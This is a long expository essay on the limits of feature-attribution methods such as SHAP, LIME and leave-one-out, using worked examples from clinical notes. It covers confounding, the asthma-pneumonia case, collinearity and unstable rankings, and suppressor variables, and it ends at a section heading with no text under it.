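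In the records, however, retinopathy is nine times as common among patients whose notes contain the word. All of these patients have diabetes, compared with only 400 of the other 8,400, or 4.8%. If the hospital decided who takes the drug without regard to diabetes, the share would be 20% with or without it. In the formulas below, x is the drug, y is retinopathy and d is whether the patient has diabetes:

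observed: P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) × P(d | x)

under intervention: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, d) × P(d)

They differ only in how they weight the patients with and without diabetes. Statisticians call the formula for the intervention the backdoor adjustment, and it is valid only if d covers every confounder. It also requires the risk for people who take metformin without having diabetes, but the hospital's notes record no such people. We can use 2% here because the example assumes the drug is harmless. A real hospital would need a trial or other medical knowledge to estimate it.

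| | With metformin | Without metformin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk, by whether the note contains the word | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Risk if everyone or no one took the drug | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0 |
| Classifier's output for a note that does not contain "diabetes" | 0.30 | 0.0255 | 0.2745 |

Adding "metformin" to a note that contains neither word raises the model's output from 0.0255 to 0.30, so the word scores 0.2745. This score correctly measures the word's effect on the model's output, but it would be wrong to read it as a medical effect, because giving the patient the drug has no effect on whether they have the predicted condition.

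Sarpong and Commey mention work by Janzing and colleagues that gives some attribution scores a causal interpretation. This interpretation requires a model that approximates the true risks well and a user who supplies the correct causal diagram.

### Common causes and consequences of disease

Diabetes is a common cause of metformin use and retinopathy, but a predictor and an outcome can also correlate for other reasons. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses causal diagrams to show the basic ways this can happen. The predictor may cause the outcome, the outcome may cause the predictor, something else may cause both, or both may influence which cases enter the analysis.

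Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate a common cause with a model that predicts heart disease and stroke, trained on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the entry for the tablets, the predicted risk falls to 8%. They think the most likely explanation is earlier high blood pressure, which the model does not include. It would have led doctors to prescribe the tablets and would also have raised the woman's risk, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking them.

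In other cases the outcome causes the word to appear. A model that predicts diabetes from notes will probably give "metformin" a high score, because doctors prescribe the drug to people who have the disease. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023) describes software that makes the same inference. If a patient on metformin had a high long-term blood sugar reading but no diabetes on the list of diagnoses, the software alerted the doctor to the likely omission. The inference is sensible, although the prescription is an effect of diabetes and not a cause.

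Drug names can also get the highest scores when a model predicts something else, such as a return to hospital. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on tables of patient data, not text, to predict who would return within 30 days. For one patient the predicted probability was about 93%, and the six highest scores all belonged to drugs, including etoposide and doxorubicin, which treat cancer, and ondansetron, which treats nausea from chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues inferred from the doses that the patient was receiving aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that might not be responding well. Some of these drugs may themselves make a return more likely, because chemotherapy has serious side effects, but the scores cannot separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of the cancer.

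### Asthma and pneumonia

A co-morbidity is a condition that a patient has alongside the condition of interest. It can change the outcome by changing the patient's care. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that a program for learning simple rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

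The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Their risk of dying is much higher without hospital care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They instead chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let them read each feature's weight.

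Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features per patient. Their new model adds up a separate term for each feature and for a few pairs of features, then converts the sum into a probability. The scores are the terms themselves, so they describe the model exactly. Asthma still lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, possibly because these patients, like those with asthma, receive earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, which can reveal kidney damage, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

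Intensive care was a step on the path from asthma to survival in those hospitals. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the treatment policy a confounding factor, but strictly, a confounder would be a common cause of both. Asthma may really have lowered the death rate there by triggering that care. The score becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose a different policy. A doctor considering sending a patient with asthma home needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is hard to estimate reliably from records in which most such patients went to intensive care.

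### Selected patients and derived labels

The way patients enter a dataset can create a correlation that does not exist in the population. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a model of covid-19 infection trained on data from a phone app. If people who exercise little and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app, then among its users, exercise will appear to raise the risk of infection.

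In an invented example, 1,000 people exercise and 1,000 do not, and 100 people in each group are infected. In both groups, 80% of the infected people use the app. Among the uninfected, 10% of those who exercise use it, compared with 50% of those who do not. As a result, 80 of the 170 app users who exercise are infected (47%), compared with 80 of the 530 who do not (15%). A model trained on these users would associate exercise strongly with infection, although exercise makes no difference to anyone's risk. Hospital notes have a similar problem because they cover only people who were ill enough, or had enough insurance, to be there.

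A random sample of the population would remove the link between exercise and infection, but not the link between metformin and retinopathy, which exists wherever doctors prescribe the drug for diabetes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this distinction between correlations that come from sampling and those that come from the world.

Labels can also produce spurious scores. Wright and colleagues note that some genetic research infers diagnoses from patients' health records when the list of diagnoses is incomplete. Suppose a researcher labelled training notes with the rule about metformin and blood sugar. A patient would then count as having diabetes partly because the record mentions metformin, and the word could score highly just because the classifier had learned the rule. Deleting the word from the record would change the label, so the word does cause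 the label, but it does not cause the disease.

### Adding the confounder to the input

Giving the model the confounder as an input removes the need to infer diabetes from the drug only if that input identifies every patient who has diabetes. The classifier in the running example already has the word "diabetes" as an input, but "metformin" still scores high because only 60% of the notes of patients with diabetes contain the word "diabetes".

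Real records can be just as incomplete. Wright and colleagues report that, among patients whose laboratory results showed diabetes, the share with diabetes on their list of diagnoses ranged from 60.2% to 99.4% across ten institutions. *Improving in-hospital diabetes awareness and transition of care* (Van Baal, Reinold and Fuhrer, 2025) examined 1,141 discharge letters for patients with diabetes or prediabetes at a German university hospital. Half of the letters, and 61% of those under usual care, mentioned neither the condition nor its treatment. Many of these patients had only just been diagnosed, which partly explains the omissions. The letters were better when the patient took a diabetes drug, so the running example probably oversimplifies by assuming that the drug and the diagnosis appear in notes independently.

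We can calculate how much the word "diabetes" helps. Among the 1,200 notes that contain it, retinopathy is equally common with and without "metformin", so the comparison correctly finds no effect. Among the other 8,800 notes, the risk is 0.30 with "metformin" and 0.0255 without. Weighting each difference by its share of the notes gives

0.12 × 0 + 0.88 × 0.2745 ≈ 0.242

The true effect is zero, so all of the 0.267 difference before adjustment is error. Adjusting for the recorded diagnosis removes less than a tenth of it.

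More complete records would leave fewer notes that mention metformin without diabetes, but would not reduce the word's effect in those that remain. If 99.4% of the notes of patients with diabetes contained the word "diabetes", only about ten notes in 10,000 would mention metformin without it, but in those ten, "metformin" would still raise the best possible classifier's output from 0.02 to 0.30. If all of these patients' notes recorded the diagnosis, no notes would contain "metformin" alone, and the training data would not determine how a classifier treats such a note.

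Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*. In their example, an analyst compares two kinds of drug for stroke patients, but the structured data don't record the confounder, an irregular heart rhythm. The analyst could use a language model to infer it from the clinical notes and then adjust for the inferred values. They show that the estimate remains biased in general unless those values are correct for every patient. Their experiments with real clinical notes and simulated drug effects produced the expected bias.

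Extra inputs can also do harm. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* warns against simply adding features, because some may lie on the path from treatment to outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of covid-19 deaths, built from the records of more than 17 million UK adults, in which smoking appeared to protect people. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it attributed part of smoking's harm to those diseases. Its developers had warned against a causal interpretation, but France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

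### "Titanic" and "not"

The words of a film review, unlike those of a hospital note, determine its label, because the label records what a reader makes of the review. Even so, words can correlate with the label for very different reasons. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares "Titanic" with "not". "Titanic" may appear mostly in favourable reviews because a dataset's reviews of famous films are mostly favourable, but replacing it with another title doesn't change a review's sentiment. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, although its effect depends on the other words.

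Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity concerns texts that contain the word x and have the label y. It is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word took the place of x:

PN = P(Y(other word) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the chance that putting x into the text would produce the label y:

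PS = P(Y(x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

Y(x) is the label the text would have with x in it, and the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over many contexts. "Titanic" has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity, because removing it often turns a negative sentence positive, but low sufficiency, because adding it to a sentence at random often does not make the sentence negative. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, and concede that by this strict definition almost every feature of language is spurious to some degree.

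The distinction affects how we should interpret an attribution score. A model has a fault if replacing "Titanic" changes its prediction, but it may be working correctly if deleting "not" does, and a model whose prediction never changed would be worse. The same is true of "no" in "no fatigue". With such words, we should look for models that react to the word but ignore its context.

Joshi and colleagues found that the two kinds of feature also need different remedies. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added two exclamation marks to some examples as an irrelevant feature, and used the share of words that the two sentences have in common as a feature that depends on context. After they balanced the labels, a model trained only on examples with exclamation marks did about as well on examples without them. However, a model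 trained only on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few. Erasing information about shared words from the model's internal representation also reduced its accuracy considerably, while erasing information about the exclamation marks had little effect.

For a label such as retinopathy, both probabilities are zero for every word in the note, including "diabetes", because editing a note cannot change anyone's eyes. To learn about the disease, we have to ask about the condition instead of the word. In the running example, about 93% of patients with both diabetes and retinopathy would not have retinopathy if they had not had diabetes, and the corresponding figure for metformin is zero. The 93% comes from (0.30 − 0.02)/0.30 and assumes that diabetes never protects anyone from retinopathy.

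### How training moves spurious words

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked inside a language model to find out how irrelevant words gain so much influence. They selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, by training it further on these labelled reviews.

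Before fine-tuning, the words with representations closest to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". "Book" moved away from words like "library" and towards "perfect" and "remarkable". To measure the shift, Chew and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before and after fine-tuning and rated them with a separate sentiment model trained on an unbiased sample. For "movie", the ratings changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the unbiased sample instead, the change was only 0.09. "Film", which they had not tied to either label, hardly moved in either case.

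The model trained on the selected reviews was 95.7% accurate on similar reviews. On ordinary reviews that contained "book" or "movie", its accuracy fell to 53.3%, little better than guessing. An attribution method that gave "movie" a strongly negative score would describe this model correctly, because the model represents the word much as it represents "disappointing".

Perfect correlations are unusual, but Chew and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same movement when only 80% or 90% of the reviews fitted the pattern. They also saw it in a standard collection of film reviews that had not been altered. In that collection, 92% of the examples with "spielberg" were positive, and after fine-tuning the name's neighbours included "exquisite" and "remarkable".

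Chew and colleagues believe that this movement gives spurious words their influence. They fine-tuned the model again with a penalty for changing its parameters. "Movie" then moved much less, and accuracy on the ordinary reviews rose from 53.3% to 91.3%. This is good evidence but not proof, because the penalty also limits everything else the model learns. They also computed each word's representation by giving the model that word alone, and a word may behave differently in a full sentence.

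### When the outcome causes the words

Attribution scores can look sensible even when the model predicts a cause from its effect. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, collected 23,801 comments that American football fans posted on Reddit during games. They trained a classifier to predict from each comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment, and scored the words with leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME.

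In fans' comments, "terrible" and "worst" counted towards losing, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" counted towards winning. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi deliberately chose an example in which the words obviously did not cause the result, but a reader who knew nothing about football might still conclude from the scores that rude comments lose games. They argue that attribution measures only the strength of an association, so a researcher can apply it to a model that predicts causes from effects and then interpret the scores from cause to effect. On this view, the scores show how winning or losing changes what fans write.

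They are right that the formulas work equally well in both directions, but the results are less certain. The classifier's mean squared error was 0.074, while a constant guess of 0.5 would achieve 0.083 if win probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi acknowledge that they relied on imperfect models and on human interpretation, and studied only one case.

Reversing the arrow is also a causal assumption, and it may be wrong for some words. For example, a good catch improves the team's chances and prompts fans to comment, so it is a common cause of the comment and the win probability.

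## What happens to the scores when conditions and drugs appear together?

Conditions and drugs tend to appear in clusters. Many people with diabetes also have high blood pressure, and doctors often prescribe them metformin with a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Drugs that a patient takes together are called co-prescribed drugs, and their names often appear in the same notes. Even in the running example, where "metformin" and "diabetes" appear independently among patients with diabetes, 960 of the 10,000 notes contain both words. If the words were independent across the whole hospital, only 192 would.

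Statisticians call strongly correlated features collinear. Correlation between words can give credit to a word that the model ignores, reverse the ranking of two words by score when a hospital retrains its model, or produce a high score for a word unrelated to the outcome.

### Credit for an ignored word

Suppose a clinic always prescribes metformin and atorvastatin together. Half of its notes contain both names and the other half contain neither. A classifier outputs 1 if a note contains "metformin" and 0 otherwise, and ignores "atorvastatin". We want to score the two words in a note that contains both.

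The conditional and interventional versions of Shapley values differ in how they define v(S), the output when we know only the words in S:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

E stands for an average over the clinic's notes. The conditional version averages the model's output over the notes that match ours on the words in S. The interventional version takes every note, changes the words in S to match ours, leaves the other words alone, and then averages the outputs.

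The conditional and interventional averages differ when S contains only "atorvastatin". Every note with "atorvastatin" also contains "metformin", so the conditional average is 1. If we instead insert "atorvastatin" into every note, only half of the notes contain "metformin", so the interventional average is 0.5.

| Words in S | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
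| "metformin" | 1 | 1 |
| "atorvastatin" | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever word enters first raises v from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word scores 0.25. In the interventional version, "metformin" adds 0.5 in either order and "atorvastatin" adds nothing, so they score 0.5 and 0.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this case, without the medical labels, to argue against the conditional version. The score of 0.25 for an ignored word is calculated correctly, even though Shapley values are supposed to give zero to a feature that contributes nothing. That guarantee applies to v, not to the model f. Under conditional averaging, v changes when we learn that the note contains "atorvastatin", because we can then infer that it contains "metformin".

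The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the correlation is weaker. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores this feature, β₁ is 0 and the score is ρβ₂x₁/2. With ρ = 0.5, β₂ = 1 and both features equal to 1, the ignored feature scores 0.25 and the other 0.75. The interventional scores are 0 and 1.

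### Intervening on the input, not on the patient

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by separating a patient's true features from the values that someone feeds into the model. The two normally match, but we can change an input without touching the patient. The inputs cause the output, because the model computes one from the other. If we set some inputs from outside, the rest keep their usual distribution, so

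E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the interventional v(S). The only causal fact this argument uses is that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues stress that they make no claim about causes outside the computer, where the predicted condition may well be a cause of the features.

"Interventional" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in a clinical trial. In the running example, with all 10,000 notes as background data, the interventional score for "metformin" is 0.112. The conditional score is the same, so choosing between the two versions does not correct the causal error.

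The argument applies to SHAP, whose scores Lundberg and Lee defined with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them with interventional averages by assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues reply that the approximation was the right quantity all along, and warn other researchers against "improving" it. They also compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's correct score to be its weight times its distance from the average. The interventional version came closer, but this is weak evidence because for a linear model the interventional Shapley value equals that quantity by definition.

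Rozenfeld also argues that conditional averaging treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions, and recommends the interventional version. If metformin prescriptions caused atorvastatin prescriptions, a method that took this into account would give "metformin" 0.5 and "atorvastatin" 0. If the causation ran the other way, the scores would be 0 and 0.5. Conditional averaging gives each word 0.25, which is the average of its scores in the two cases.

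### Notes that no doctor would write

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. To score our note, the software had to process notes with "atorvastatin" but not "metformin", which the clinic has never produced. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Mixing values from different people can create a licensed driver who is too young to hold a licence. Removing words from clinical notes can likewise leave incoherent text.

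A model's output for such inputs may be little more than an accident of training. Consider four classifiers for the clinic:

| The classifier outputs 1 if the note contains | Interventional score of "metformin" | Interventional score of "atorvastatin" | Conditional score of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "metformin" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "atorvastatin" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| at least one of them | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
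| both of them | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four classifiers give the same output for every note the clinic has written. Their conditional scores are therefore the same, while their interventional scores vary with how each one behaves on notes the clinic has never written. This difference matters if the hospital moves the model to a clinic where doctors prescribe metformin alone, because the four classifiers will make different predictions there. The interventional scores give some warning of this.

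Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They mention that Slack and colleagues exploited the interventional version's weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases SHAP generates. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

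Conditional scores are hard to calculate exactly because d features require 2ᵈ distributions. In practice, someone has to build a second model of how the features relate, and its errors affect the scores. The scores also depend on which redundant features we count. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a note contains both "hypertension" and "metformin", and each word appears independently in half of the notes. In a note with both, each word scores 0.375. Now suppose the hospital's software always prints the brand name "Glucophage" after "metformin", and we score it as a third word. The conditional scores become 0.417 for "hypertension" and 0.167 for each name of the drug, although the model's output is the same for every real note.

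Giving credit to a feature the model ignores can still be useful. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and colleagues, who want an audit to find features that influence a decision through a proxy. If a lending model uses postcodes that closely correlate with race, a conditional score for race can reveal the connection, even though changing the race entry would not change the output.

Rozenfeld mentions other researchers' compromise of using the interventional version to explain the model and the conditional version to explore relationships in the data. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes a relationship in the data for a causal one. The interventional version's problems, which Rozenfeld considers merely practical, are hard to avoid with text because almost any random removal of words produces a note that no doctor would write. Some researchers instead build Shapley values on a causal diagram,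 which requires knowing at least part of the diagram. Kumar and colleagues see this dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation, while Rozenfeld sees being able to include such knowledge as a strength.

### Rankings that flip after retraining

Training usually involves chance, such as random starting weights or random samples of the records, so a clinic that retrains its classifier could get the first of the four classifiers one month and the second the next. "Metformin" would top the interventional ranking in one month and "atorvastatin" in the other, although the predictions for real notes would not change.

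Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can fully avoid this conflict. They rank features by a single score for the whole model, such as the average absolute SHAP value over many cases, and define three properties that we might want:

- The ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
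- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

Here, "faithful" means only that the ranking matches the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model correctly. "Complete" does not mean that the scores add up to the prediction.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one of our two drugs first, say "metformin". Because it is stable, it must put "metformin" first for every model. But some model scores "atorvastatin" higher, and a faithful ranking must put "atorvastatin" first for that model, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

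This result differs from the one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which concerns what one can learn from the scores about a single model. As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, the result nearly restates its assumption, because a fixed ranking cannot agree with models that disagree with one another. Its practical importance depends on how often good models disagree.

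Caraker and colleagues show that disagreement is unavoidable when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike. Each feature then has a probability of one half of ranking above the other. This argument assumes that exact ties between scores have probability zero, which they support only informally. The disagreement disappears if the features are uncorrelated, if training always yields the same model, or if the method has a built-in bias toward one feature.

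Two features must be both correlated and about equally important for their ranking to be unstable, although the paper's subtitle says only that no ranking has all three properties "under collinearity". Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on measurements of breast tumours and recorded the flip rate, which is roughly how often retraining reverses the order of two features. For two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, the flip rate was 48%. For another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, it was 2%. A loan dataset had three correlated pairs, and none of them was unstable. In clinical text, instability is most likely between words that carry nearly the same information, such as the name of a disease and the drug that treats only that disease.

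Conditional Shapley values help in the clinic where the two drugs always appear together, because they give both drugs the same score in every possible model. When the correlation is imperfect, the scores can differ. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility result then applies again if the features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal diagram. Their experiments are less conclusive, partly because they used SHAP's interventional mode, which, as they note, does not compute quite the same quantity as the theorem uses. Two of their tables also disagree, with one giving a flip rate of 48% and the other zero for the same correlation of 0.9 and difference of 0.2 between the effects.

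### How often rankings flip

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Among pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5, they called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Six of nine healthcare-related datasets had an unstable pair.

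A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair among thousands is unstable, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, since 20 models often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But chance can also inflate the figure. By their calculation, a pair with a true disagreement rate of only 5% still crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, and a large dataset has many pairs that could cross it by chance. When they varied the settings of XGBoost on eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% of those datasets were unstable.

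### Averaging and its price

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that trains many models and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over them. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal averages. DASH uses a statistical test to find the differences that are too small to report and lists those features as tied, so the ranking is stable but no longer orders every pair of features.

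The number of models needed depends on the pair. Let Δ be the true difference between the features' average scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To keep the flip rate at 5% or less, the required number of models is about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the two measurements of tumour size, Δ/σ is only about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. The observed flip rate for this pair was 45% with one model, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models and so no second average of 50 to compare with the first.

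Training 25 or more large language models would be expensive, and the average scores describe what the training method tends to produce from the data, not the one model the hospital uses. A doctor who asks why this model gave this patient a high risk needs the single model's scores. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting those scores next to the average, with a warning about instability. Averaging also doesn't remove confounding. If every model relies on "metformin" as a sign of diabetes, the average scores will reflect that reliance.

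### From decision trees to text

The core theorem applies to any type of model with the Rashomon property, but much of the rest of the paper is about trees. For boosted trees such as XGBoost's, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio between the scores of two equally useful features. The feature that the first tree chooses should score 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but in real trees they measured between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on depth. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

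On the tumour data, 87% of the 435 pairs of features were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. SHAP's random sampling explains little of the networks' instability, because only 11% of the pairs were unstable when Caraker and colleagues scored one fixed network repeatedly.

Two experiments used text. The first trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, using weighted word counts as features. In 60% of the posts, the highest-scoring word changed between models, so the top word a reader saw would depend on which model was explained. Across the whole collection, however, only two pairs of words had flip rates above 10%, the highest being "eternal" and "hell" at 18.6%. Most words were only weakly correlated, so the theorem's mechanism probably explains little of the change within individual posts.

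In the second experiment, Caraker and colleagues ranked words by the attention they received in DistilBERT, a small language model. They fine-tuned the model five times on sentences from film reviews and compared neighbouring words in ten test sentences. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad". With only five models, one that orders a pair differently is enough to make the pair count as unstable. When they added random noise to the model's attention weights instead of retraining it, 88% of the pairs were unstable, but this noise changed the weights much more than fine-tuning did. They present these results as preliminary evidence, not as an extension of the theorem, because attention weights are not SHAP values.

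### Words that cancel noise

In the examples so far, every high-scoring word at least correlated with the outcome. A suppressor variable does not. Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example with an outcome Y and two features. The second feature, X₂, is independent of Y, and the first is

X₁ = Y − X₂

Because X₁ + X₂ = Y, the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1 and predicts Y perfectly, even though X₂ alone predicts nothing.

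The same thing can happen in text. Suppose half of a hospital's wards use a discharge form called F12, with the printed heading "Diabetes". Doctors on all wards also write "diabetes" once if the patient has it. The word then appears y + x₂ times, where y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and x₂ is 1 for a note on form F12. The choice of form is unrelated to the patient's health, but a model can still recover the diagnosis exactly by counting "diabetes" and subtracting 1 if it finds "F12".

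The output is 0 for the F12 note of a patient without diabetes. Deleting "F12" raises the output to 1, so its leave-one-out score is −1. If 20% of patients have diabetes, the interventional Shapley values are −0.5 for "F12" and +0.3 for the count of "diabetes". The conditional Shapley values are −0.1 for each. In both versions, the score for the form's name is at least as large in magnitude as the score for the disease.

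Editing the text and changing the hospital have different effects here. If a ward switches to F12, the heading and the form's name both appear in its notes and cancel in the model's calculation, so the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits one of them without the other. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about their example, where intervening on X₂ in the world also changes X₁ and so affects neither Y nor the model's output.

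Their other example has noise that the model can only partly remove. The outcome Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are random noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₂ contains no information about Y, but it does help to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is (c × s₁/s₂) × X₂. Subtracting it gives

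X₁ − (c × s₁/s₂) × X₂

This contains all of Y, but the variance of the noise has fallen from s₁² to s₁²(1 − c²). If X₁ has a weight of 1, the best weight for X₂ is therefore −c × s₁/s₂. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, that weight is about −1.01, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of the informative feature. Its magnitude grows without limit as s₂ approaches zero with c and s₁ fixed.

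Haufe and colleagues also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease better by comparing each reading with the typical reading for the patient's age. If the typical reading is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 70, a reading of 140 is high for the younger patient and normal for the older one. Age then receives an attribution score because it helps the model make use of the blood pressure reading, although the disease is equally common at all ages.

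In a causal diagram, the outcome and the suppressor both have arrows to the informative feature. Unlike a confounder, the suppressor has no arrow to the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders.

### The statistical association property

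To rule out suppressors, Haufe and colleagues use a criterion called the statistical association property. A method has this property if a feature gets a non-zero score only when it is statistically associated with the outcome:

score of Xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

With real data, a score must differ significantly from zero for the intended uses, but this is not enough. In the running example, the word "metformin" meets this requirement even though the drug is harmless.

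Haufe and colleagues list the following methods as lacking the property:

- gradients and integrated gradients;
- LIME;
- Shapley values and both versions of SHAP, although the result for Shapley values may depend on how v(S) is defined;
- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass the output back through a network layer by layer;
- counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would change the prediction;
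- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures the loss of accuracy;
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature;
- pixel flipping, which removes features and measures the loss of accuracy.

Wilming and colleagues derived several of these results from the example with noise. Permutation importance, for instance, gives X₂ a score of 2α²c²s₁², where α is the weight of X₁ after rescaling. The score is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. Researchers often use pixel flipping to test other attribution methods, but removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so methods that highlight suppressors score well on this test. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate benchmark, in which linear classifiers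 were trained on artificial images with known class-related pixels. Most of the methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, could not separate these pixels from suppressors.

A method called Pattern does reject the suppressor, X₂, in both examples. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for X₂. Newer versions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend it to non-linear models. But because Pattern measures association, it also credits any word that accompanies the one the model uses. In the clinic where metformin and atorvastatin always appear together, it would give both words the same score, although the classifier ignores one of them.

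### Should a score include suppressors?

A score meant to describe only the model should include suppressors. The classifier in the form example depends on "F12", so removing this token because it has nothing to do with diabetes would make the predictions worse. Wilming and colleagues allow for this view by distinguishing features that influence the model from features associated with the outcome. In their example, both features influence the model, but only one is associated with the outcome.

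They worry that readers treat the first set as if it were the second. They imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, and a clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex is a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues describe the opposite mistake in hiring. A model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence from other features, and an auditor who sees only the score could mistake this for discrimination.

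The statistical association property is therefore a reasonable requirement for scores that people will use to draw conclusions about the disease, but not for scores that only describe the model. It can be too strict even for conclusions about the disease, because it considers each feature separately. Suppose a drug raises the risk of a disease in patients with one variant of a gene and lowers it by the same amount in an equally large group with another variant. Overall, the drug would have no association with the disease, so a method with the property would have to give it a score of zero, even though it raises the risk for half of the patients who take it.

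## Do the scores show which words the model depends on?

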